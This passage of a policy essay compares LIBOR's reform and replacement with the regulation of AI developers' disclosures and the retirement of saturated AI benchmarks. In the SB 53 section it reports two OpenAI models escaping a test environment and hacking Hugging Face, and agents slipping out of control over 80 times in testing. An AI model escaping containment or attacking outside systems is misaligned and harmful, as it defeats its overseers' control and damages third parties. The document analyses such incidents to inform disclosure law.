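EURIBOR lost an even larger share of its banks. Its panel shrank from 48 members to fewer than 20 and has since recovered to 21, so each contribution that counts toward the average now makes up one fifteenth of it, up from one thirty-fourth. Fear of fines was one cause. Banks also merged, many borrowed less from one another, and the new controls cost money even for banks that were not under suspicion.

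### A safe harbour for gas traders

American companies often base natural gas prices on indices, which private publishers compile from deals that buyers and sellers report to them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators found that traders at several firms had reported false prices and invented deals. Dynegy, one of those firms, agreed in December 2002 to pay $5 million. Reporting was voluntary, and many companies stopped reporting because of the scandal.

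In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) offered a "safe harbour" to companies that kept reporting prices. Under the terms as restated in FERC (2005), a company that adopts and follows the commission's reporting standards can expect FERC to presume that its reports are accurate and made in good faith. FERC will not penalise it for inadvertent errors. The presumption is rebuttable, so FERC can still punish a company that deliberately reports false prices.

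The safe harbour did not stop companies from leaving. *FERC Updates Voluntary Gas Price Reporting Policy* (Krieger, 2022) describes a "dramatic decline" in reporting since 2010. Companies can use an index without contributing to it, and as more of them agreed to pay the index price, there were fewer independently priced deals to report. In 2020 FERC proposed writing the safe harbour into its regulations to encourage more reporting. It revised its reporting policy in 2022, for example by allowing companies to audit themselves every two years instead of every year, but did not act on the safe harbour proposal (FERC, 2022). One commissioner complained that his colleagues gave no reason (Danly, 2022, *Commissioner James Danly Statement*).

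The commission has since voted unanimously to drop the proposal while keeping the policy. According to Argus, which compiles price indices itself, the commission's reasons included that more companies were reporting than when it first made the proposal, and that in over two decades it had neither investigated nor fined anyone for an inadvertent error. That record may reassure a company's lawyers more than a formal rule would. But the safe harbour was in place during both the decline and the recovery, so it can't explain the difference between them, and the lighter duties may have contributed more to the recovery.

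### What AI law punishes

Three laws now deal directly with what developers tell the public or regulators about their most capable models:

| Law | Date | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
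| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million at first, $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Answers to the regulator's requests for information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A false score for coding or office work would therefore rarely break this law.

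California's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the section on fines covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill.

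SB 53 also penalises some failures to report. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. However, the developer writes the framework itself and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that fears being fined for breaking its commitments can commit to less.

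New York's law closely follows California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments in March gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules, a power California's law does not provide. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and may have to pay $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information in it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* points out that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Illinois has also passed a transparency law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal authorities may still override or challenge all of these laws.

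Fines under the EU AI Act can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The regulator can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so it doesn't have to prove that the developer lied. It can also fine a developer for refusing to answer. But a misleading score in a launch post would fall under these rules only if the developer repeated it in reply to a request from the regulator.

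### The first accusations under SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first alleged breach of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them.

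OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no definitive test of such independence and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

An outsider will find it hard to show that OpenAI broke its framework if the wording supports two readings and the decisive measurement is an internal opinion. The good-faith exemption would make it even harder to punish OpenAI for saying it had complied. There would be much less to dispute if the framework explicitly applied the safeguards to every model in the high category, or specified the test that would excuse a model.

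In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. This counts against the idea that developers disclose only what they must, although Hugging Face also knew about the attack and could have revealed it.

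The attorney general continued to investigate and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, citing its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, p. 1). California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and how closely it monitored them. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring a penalty equal to the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

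OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that number is now part of the case against it. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding details and answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If a court agrees, developers could equally learn from the case that obstruction is punished. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

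*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future laws, by trusting companies to disclose what they find and giving government the means to check. A regulator that also wants to punish bad findings should make the penalty for hiding an incident clearly larger than the penalty for having one, so that developers disclose more incidents.

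### Accuracy claims to customers and investors

Ordinary consumer law covers the commercial claims that the new AI laws leave out. Workado, a small American company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had developed the tool mainly for academic writing, and that in independent testing on other kinds of text it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that forbids Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers.

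Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' records for Texas hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious factual errors) of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed that when it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or hire an independent auditor to support them.

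Neither company paid a fine, and neither is comparable in size to the leading AI developers, so the cases provide little evidence about deterrence. But an advertiser in the United States must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC did not need to prove that anyone at Workado disbelieved the 98% figure, whereas English prosecutors had to prove what LIBOR submitters believed. The same approach would suit a score that is accurate under one set of conditions but advertised as if it applied under all conditions.

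State authorities can also sue for money under consumer law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, partly under its deceptive trade practices law, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). That case is about ChatGPT's safety, but a misleading score in an advertisement could also be a deceptive practice.

Separately, a developer that sells shares in the United States, publicly or privately, can be liable for misleading investors about something important. A stock-market listing increases this risk, because many shareholders can sue together when the price falls and the company can be liable for a false statement in its offering document even if it believed the statement. For a score in a launch post, shareholders would normally have to prove more: that the score mattered to investors, that the company knew or recklessly ignored that it was misleading, and that they lost money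 when the truth came out.

Regulators have already brought a case of this kind. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its AI system removed the need for restaurant staff to take drive-through orders. Most orders still needed human help.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main securities anti-fraud rule by omitting information unless the omission makes one of its other statements misleading. A listed developer that tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by publishing no score.

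### Late cards and dropped tests

Developers were publishing late or incomplete reports before any of the new AI laws applied to them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

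Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model above the computing threshold can no longer wait weeks to publish its risk summaries. But a developer could still use OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing about GPT-4.1 if its model is below the threshold, and outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing the developer used.

Overall disclosure also seems to have declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rates companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed the criteria. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared developers' own reports with outsiders' evaluations. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and had declined on topics such as bias and environmental impact, while outsiders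 covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows details such as how much electricity it used to train a model.

A developer can also publish an otherwise full report that leaves out a particular test. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities its framework tracks, and said it would handle that risk through other policies. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because it had found many faulty tasks and signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training.

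The second decision is easy to defend, because readers had good reason to distrust the test and OpenAI published its evidence. A developer could make such decisions easier to judge by announcing them before it runs the test on its next model. It could also publish one last result from the old test alongside results from any replacement, so that readers can see whether the change makes the new model look better.

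### What a missing score tells readers

If readers assume the worst about missing scores, developers may have to publish them even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers' models scored 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which, so they assume that a silent developer scored the average, 70%. The developers with 80% and 90% publish to show that they did better. Readers then lower their estimate for the other three to 60%, so the developer with 70% publishes too. That lowers the estimate for the last two to 55%, so the developer with 60% publishes. Only the developer with 50% stays silent, and readers can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

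This reasoning depends on readers knowing that each developer has a score to publish. Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, and that their models would have scored 70% on average. If the two developers with scores of 50% and 60% stay silent, readers can't distinguish them from developers without a score, and will estimate about 66% for any silent developer. Both then look better than if they had published their scores.

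People may also be too trusting. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no report tended to assume that what the other side was hiding was better than it was.

Heavy penalties for false statements would make unreported results even harder to interpret. A developer might withhold a good safety result because its lawyers fear a dispute over the wording, so readers could no longer assume that an unreported result was bad.

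A modest rule would restore much of the pressure by requiring developers to state, for each test on an agreed list, whether they had run it on the model they were releasing. A "yes" without a score would reveal no dangerous detail, but readers would know that the developer had a result and had chosen to withhold it. A false "no" would be much easier to prove than a misleading opinion about catastrophic risk, because the company's own records would contradict it. A developer could still avoid running a test when it expected a bad result, but if most of its rivals answered "yes", customers could ask why it had not run the test.

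### Making developers report

Compulsory reporting suits AI better than it suited LIBOR. A bank that nobody had lent money to had no real deal to report, so a regulator could only have forced it to guess, whereas a developer can always run a test. A legislature could make reporting a short list of results a condition of selling the most capable models, much as Evans and Abrantes-Metz wanted to tie reporting to trading. It would also have to specify the test settings or let an outside evaluator run the tests, because a developer that reports unwillingly might put very little effort into finding dangerous abilities.

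Compulsion also permits larger fines, because submitters can't leave. But larger fines would still be unfair to a developer that made an honest mistake, and they might encourage it to hide a mistake it discovered. A safe harbour could deal with both problems. As in the gas model, a developer that had filed its test plan in advance and kept complete records would be presumed to have acted in good faith. If it discovered an error, it could correct the score within 30 days, as prominently as it had first published it, and pay no fine.

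The good-faith exemption in SB 53 is less useful for this purpose. It does not tell a developer in advance which precautions count as reasonable, and it does not reward corrections. It may also lead to another argument about what somebody believed, whereas an auditor can check whether a developer followed a published standard.

The safe harbour should not cover runs that a developer deliberately left out, since those are not errors. It should also include some defence against a company that inflates its scores at launch, collects orders, and then "corrects" the scores a month later. Repeated downward corrections could be a sign of this. If honest errors were equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance that ten corrections in a row would all be downward would be 1 in 1,024. But honest errors will tend to raise published scores, because a team looks for faults before publishing a disappointing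 result and often doesn't when the result is good. Ten downward corrections in a row would therefore justify an audit, but not a fine on their own.

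## What replacing a benchmark costs

Fines and safe harbours can improve the reporting of a figure, but a figure that no longer measures anything people need has to be replaced. To replace LIBOR, the authorities had to build new rates, and users had to move their old contracts onto them. Any mismatch between an old rate and its replacement moved money from one side of a contract to the other. A record that went back decades ended, and the new rules created compliance work that continues every year.

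AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner than LIBOR did, but replacing one has so far been easy because few contracts or laws depend on any particular score.

### Why nobody wanted to leave LIBOR first

When Bailey asked people in the market why they used LIBOR, they most often said that others used it, that the alternatives were less established, and that contracts based on them were harder to trade. Duffie and Stein explain that banks first adopted LIBOR in the 1970s and 1980s because it tracked their own borrowing costs. The derivatives traders who came later were far more numerous and mostly had no use for its bank-risk component, but they accepted it so they could trade in the same market as everyone else.

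Suppose a new rate would suit every trader better than LIBOR, by half a basis point per trade. Trading in a rate that nobody else uses costs an extra two basis points, and this extra cost falls in proportion to the share of the market using the rate, reaching zero when everyone uses it. The first trader to leave LIBOR would gain half a basis point and lose two, so nobody leaves first, even though all traders would be better off if they left together. In this example, leaving pays only after three eighths of the market has left.

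In the 2012 review that HM Treasury published, Wheatley also argued that replacing LIBOR could be justified only by clear evidence of severe damage, together with a quick and orderly way to switch. He saw no obvious alternative for many of its uses, which was a fair judgement at the time, since SOFR, the overnight rate that eventually replaced dollar LIBOR, did not yet exist. But repairing LIBOR did nothing to reduce people's reliance on it. Wheatley estimated that at least $300 trillion of contracts relied on LIBOR, and the Bank of England cites a 2020 estimate of about $400 trillion. The two figures may not be comparable, but they give no sign of a decline.

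In 2014, American authorities set up the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of private firms, to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. The committee recalled in its closing report (ARRC, 2023) that most people in the market treated its work as a precaution until July 2017, when Bailey told them in a speech not to count on LIBOR after 2021. Bailey had in mind the Swiss rate TOIS. People had known for some time that TOIS would not survive, but they began serious work on leaving it only once it had an end date. A credible deadline solves the traders' problem, because a rate that is about to disappear is a bad one to trade, however many others still use it.

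Many borrowers still waited until close to the deadline. The LSTA, the trade association for the American loan market, cites a count of 84 large business loans whose parties publicly amended their terms in May 2023, and 207 in June, the last month before the dollar panel closed (LSTA, 2023).

### Contracts that did not say what came next

A fallback is a contract term that says what replaces a financial benchmark if it ends. Most LIBOR contracts had fallbacks that could cope with a few days without a rate, but not with its permanent end. ARRC describes what the typical terms would have done:

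- **Derivatives.** The parties would ask several banks for quotes. If fewer than two banks answered, the contract did not specify what anyone owed.
- **Business loans.** After a similar request for quotes, the loan would switch to a base rate such as the prime rate, which was usually well above LIBOR.
- **Floating-rate notes.** If no banks gave quotes, the interest would freeze at the last published LIBOR, which would turn a floating rate into a fixed one.
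- **Adjustable mortgages.** The holder of the loan could choose a new rate, but the contract usually did not say whether to adjust the margin on top of it.

In June 2023 the American prime rate was 8.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above three-month LIBOR. A company that owed $10 million could have paid up to $270,000 a year more if its loan had switched from LIBOR to prime, not counting any difference in the lender's margin. Changing the terms of a note usually required every holder to agree, so a single investor who refused or could not be found was enough to block the change.

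The largest contracts were often the easiest to move. Jones and McCrank (2021) report that about 80% of LIBOR contracts by value were derivatives that passed through clearing houses, companies that stand between buyer and seller and set the rules for both. One clearing house, LCH, planned to convert 200,000 sterling swaps with a notional value of $20 trillion over a single weekend. For other derivatives, the industry association ISDA published a protocol in 2020. If two firms both signed it, they added a proper fallback to their existing contracts without renegotiating each one.

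That left the contracts that nobody could practically amend. The law firm Seyfarth cites an estimate that $16 trillion of dollar contracts without replacement terms would outlast LIBOR. Congress dealt with these in the LIBOR Act of March 2022, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) explains how the law works. If a contract named a clear replacement that didn't depend on LIBOR or on polling banks, the parties kept it. If it had no fallback, or only an unworkable one, it moved automatically to a rate based on SOFR. If it gave somebody the power to choose the replacement, the SOFR-based rate applied only if that person hadn't chosen by the deadline. Nobody could sue over the use of that rate. The parties could agree in writing to stay outside the law.

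Synthetic LIBOR gave the remaining contracts more time, especially those governed by foreign law, which Congress could not rewrite. It lasted 15 months for the dollar and up to 27 months for sterling.

### The five-year median

Because LIBOR's premium normally kept it above an overnight rate, replacing it with that rate without an adjustment would have benefited every borrower at the lender's expense. For derivatives, the *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* sets the new payment at the overnight rate, compounded over the period of the loan, plus a fixed spread equal to the median gap between the two rates over five years.

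Short panics hardly affect a median. If the gap is 25 basis points in 59 months out of 60 and 125 in the other, the mean is about 26.7 and the median is 25. Paul, Weiss' *LIBOR Cessation* gives the window as the five years before 5 March 2021, when the FCA announced the end dates. According to ISDA, that announcement fixed the spreads for all 35 rates, including the dollar rates that banks would keep submitting for two more years. From then on, nobody could change the spread by misreporting a rate. The LIBOR Act made spreads calculated by the same method part of American law, including 0.26161% for three-month LIBOR and 0.71513% for twelve-month.

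As an example of the conversion, a company has borrowed $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2%. The last LIBOR fixing, on 30 June 2023, was 5.54543%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Libor Rates Set for Last Time, Closing Books on Five-Decade Run* (2023). That was 26.6 basis points above the overnight index swap rate, which reflects what traders expect overnight rates to average over the three months.

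1. The swap rate was 5.54543% − 0.266%, or about 5.279%.
2. Adding the fixed spread of 0.26161% gives about 5.541%.
3. With the 2% margin, the company pays 7.541% instead of 7.545%.

The company saves about $110 on a quarterly bill of about $188,600. The actual contract would use a SOFR-based rate, which may differ slightly from this swap rate, and each basis point of difference changes the quarterly bill by $250.

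The match was so close partly by luck. If the gap that day had been only 10 basis points, the company would have paid about $16,000 a year more after the switch, and its lender would have received that much more. Households got some protection from such jumps because the spread on consumer loans moved in a straight line over one year, from the gap on the last day to its final value, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. On a $300,000 mortgage, a rise from 10 to 26 basis points would cost about $480 a year, but only about half that in the first year.

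A fixed spread preserves payments but loses information about stress at banks. Synthetic dollar LIBOR, as LSTA points out, was a forward-looking version of SOFR plus the same spread. If a large bank had collapsed in early 2024, the gap between three-month synthetic LIBOR and that rate would still have been 26.161 basis points. A chart of LIBOR from 2007 to 2024 shows the panic of 2008, but it could not have shown another one in the last 15 months.

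### Roughly ten billion dollars

Jones and McCrank quote an estimate by the consultancy Oliver Wyman that banks had spent around $10 billion on replacing LIBOR by December 2021. That is slightly more than the roughly $9 billion they had paid in fines by 2017, but less than 0.005% of the $265 trillion of contracts then outstanding.

Other figures make the estimate plausible. In early 2018, Oliver Wyman's *What Does a Migration Away from LIBOR Mean for Financial Services Firms?* reported early industry estimates of more than $200 million for some banks. EY (2021) surveyed banks' budgets and found that most of the world's largest would spend over $100 million that year, while most local banks would spend under $25 million. Computer systems and rewriting contracts made up more than half of the total. According to American Banker's *Libor exit to cost global banks $100 million each this year*,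 most firms in the survey expected to spend less than $50 million over the following two years. If each of the about thirty banks in the largest category spent $200 million to $300 million in all, together they would spend $6 billion to $9 billion.

Oliver Wyman and EY both sold advice on the transition, so they had some reason to make it sound difficult. But the estimate leaves out the 2023 switch away from dollar LIBOR and all spending by companies, investment funds and public bodies. ARRC described the American private sector's effort only as "billions of dollars and millions of hours of work". Its working groups involved more than 400 organisations.

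Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, called the end of LIBOR "the epitome of a quiet regulatory success" in a joint statement with the Bank of England. Both institutions were praising a project they had helped organise, but the trade associations that had to live with the result broadly agreed. ICMA's *Minutes of the LIBOR Trade Association Working Party meeting* (2023) record that the dollar switch went well, although a few companies ran out of time and may have ended up paying the prime rate.

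Much of the money was spent protecting the parties from flaws in their own contracts. ARRC concluded that they could have avoided these "very considerable efforts" by writing workable fallbacks from the start. Building and adopting a better rate would still have cost something, but adding a paragraph to each new contract takes far less effort than passing an act of Congress.

### Rules that outlasted LIBOR

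The scandal also led to the EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It covered administrators of almost every kind of financial benchmark, including obscure share indices that nobody had much reason to manipulate.

Both jurisdictions have since reconsidered their rules. The revised EU rules generally cover an ordinary financial benchmark only if at least €50 billion of contracts and investments refer to it. The European Commission (2025) expected this to remove 80% to 90% of administrators from scope. The changes apply from 1 January 2026, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). Administrators of smaller financial benchmarks, above €20 billion, may opt in.

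The UK government's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025) proposed a cut of up to the same size, which could leave five to nine of about 45 domestic administrators regulated. The government credited the old rules with protecting standards and helping the LIBOR transition, but called much of their burden disproportionate to the risk. It wanted to regulate only where a failure could do serious damage and users had no practical substitute.

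Declarations of compliance were not always trustworthy. LIBOR's administrator had declared that it met the IOSCO principles, but ARRC ignored the declaration and judged for itself whether banks did enough of the relevant borrowing. ARRC later noted that the administrators of several credit-sensitive rates, and the auditors they had hired, had vouched for rates that IOSCO then found deficient. If every small AI test required that kind of paperwork, volunteers and university groups would probably stop making them, and customers would learn little about which tests to trust.

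### What refers to an AI score

The cost of replacing an AI benchmark depends on who has tied a decision to it.

Most thresholds for dangerous abilities in developers' safety frameworks are descriptions, such as meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. A developer can replace a test that is no longer useful without rewriting such a threshold, but outsiders can't check whether the new test is equally strict.

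Laws mostly refer to quantities that are easier to count than benchmark results. California's SB 53 uses computing operations and revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the European Commission may also consider benchmark results when classifying models. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits on capability, possibly measured by perplexity. If those limits became law, the measure would be much more binding, because whether a company could continue could depend on a single number.

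A hospital might require any system it buys to score at least 85% on a named medical test. If the test's makers retire it halfway through a five-year contract, that contract, like a LIBOR note, depends on a discontinued benchmark. Forecasters have the same problem on a smaller scale. A question such as "Will any model score 90% on this test by 2028?" has no answer if the test closes in 2027, unless whoever wrote it specified what should happen then.

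AI benchmarks stop being useful quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The tier had lasted 14 months, compared with 55 years for LIBOR.

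The original paper on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The benchmark's makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The difference of about six points between the last two scores doesn't show which version is harder, because the scores come from different models and different testers.

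### Converting one version's scores into another's

To compare two versions of a benchmark, testers need models that have taken both. OpenAI's o1 and o3 took both versions of the virology test that Reed and colleagues examined. Each scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o1 scored 24 points lower and o3 only 15 points lower. Anyone who had calculated the spread between the versions from o1 alone would have predicted the same harder-version score for o3 and missed its entire improvement over o1.

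The problem gets worse near 100%. In this invented example, models A, B and C take both versions at the time of the switch, and D and E come out later:

| Model | Old version | New version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| D | 96.4% | 75% | 21.4 |
| E | 98.8% | 90% | 8.8 |

The LIBOR method would take the median gap of the first three models, 40 points, and add it to every later score. Model D, which scored 75% on the new version, would then have an equivalent score of 115% on the old one. Interest rates have no upper limit, so adding a fixed spread never produces an impossible figure. But a test score can't exceed 100%, so the gap has to shrink as models approach that limit on the old version.

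Odds work better here. Model C gets nine answers right for every one it gets wrong on the old version, and one right for every one wrong on the new. Its odds fall by a factor of nine, and the example assumes that the new questions reduce the other four models' odds by the same factor. Real tests rarely fit that assumption exactly, but multiplying or dividing the odds never gives a score above 100%.

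The choice of conversion method matters most when a rule depends on the result. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards at 80% on the old version. Subtracting 40 points moves the threshold to 40% on the new version, while dividing the odds by nine moves it to about 31%. A model that scores 35% on the new version would need the safeguards under the second method but not the first, so a developer that chose the method after seeing the score could decide whether the safeguards applied. The industry prevented this with LIBOR by settling the formula for the spreads before the announcement.

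Even the better method fails when models score close to the maximum on the old test. On a test of 50 problems, a model that solves 48 has odds of 24 to 1, which convert to about 73% on the new version. Solving one more raises the converted score to about 84%. If the model solves all 50, its odds are infinite and the formula gives 100%, whatever the model's real ability. Testers therefore need to run both versions while models still score well below the maximum on the old one. They can use older, weaker models later, but only if the developers still offer them.

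A refined version can also raise scores. Suppose 10% of the old answer key is wrong, so that a model gets no credit for correct answers to those questions. A model that knows 20% of the answers scores 18% on the old version and 20% on the corrected one, while a model that knows 90% scores 81% and then 90%. In this example, the gap between the two versions grows as models improve. If the makers of a revised test publish each model's results question by question, anyone can recalculate the old scores without the removed questions.

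### The price of a test run

Running both versions costs very little by LIBOR's standards. In *The rise of AI 'reasoning' models is making benchmarking more expensive*, Wiggers (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven tests, compared with $109 for GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine sets of tasks, or less than $2 a run.

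Prices have changed since 2025, and models now work on some tasks for much longer, so a rough calculation is more useful than either figure. If a model writes 50,000 tokens for each of 1,000 questions, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, one run costs $1,250. Testing ten models on two versions would cost $25,000. If each model needs five attempts at every question to measure reliability, the total would be $125,000.

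Human labor costs more than computing. If a test has 100 tasks that each take an expert eight hours, and experts charge $100 an hour, a single human score for comparison costs $80,000. Writing the questions adds to the expense. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for them. A tester that has to build a new exam every 14 months pays these costs each time, whereas SOFR's administrator collects records of loans that people would have made anyway.

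### Whether to settle on a standard now

Replacing an AI benchmark costs less before people rely on it. If 500 contracts refer to a score and each needs $20,000 of legal work to amend, amending them all costs $10 million, 400 times the $25,000 cost of the test runs. Most of that legal work would not be needed today.

This is not a reason for governments to quickly choose one test and make everyone use it. LIBOR was a sensible early choice for banks that wanted to match their loans to their borrowing costs, but for decades afterward it was a poor choice for most of the people using it. An official AI test could likewise attract users simply because others already quoted it. Developers would train for it, and its scores would soon exaggerate what their models could do elsewhere. A government looking for a difficult test in July 2025 might have picked FrontierMath's Tier 4, and a three-year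 rule based on it would have been useless in less than 18 months.

Letting every developer choose its own test until a good standard emerges would be the opposite mistake. For years, traders waited for others to leave LIBOR first, and the delay in agreeing on a standard for AI already hurts customers who can't compare models. But agreeing early on a standard way to record settings and attempts is much less risky than agreeing early on the questions, because the same method can still be used when the questions change.

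Rules that refer to a benchmark score need a fallback, which is harder to write than one for a financial rate. Contracts based on SOFR can list substitutes in advance. Under ARRC's recommended model terms, the first substitute is a rate recommended by the Federal Reserve, followed by another overnight bank rate and then the Federal Reserve's own target. These rates move so similarly that no spread adjustment is needed. Rule writers usually can't name an AI benchmark's successor in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

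A rule could instead follow the LIBOR Act by naming someone to choose the replacement and setting a default if they don't. For example, when the best score passes 90%, an independent evaluator might have 90 days to name a new test and publish a conversion between the two sets of scores, based on models scored on both. If the evaluator missed the deadline, the rule would treat any model above 90% on the old test as having crossed the safety threshold. Developers would then have a reason to want a good replacement on time and to keep their older models available for the comparison.

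The other difficulty is giving enough notice. According to the UK government, financial firms have told the FCA that they could manage the end of a financial benchmark with 12 months' warning. For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, that warning would have had to come two months after launch, when the best models were still failing nearly all of its problems.
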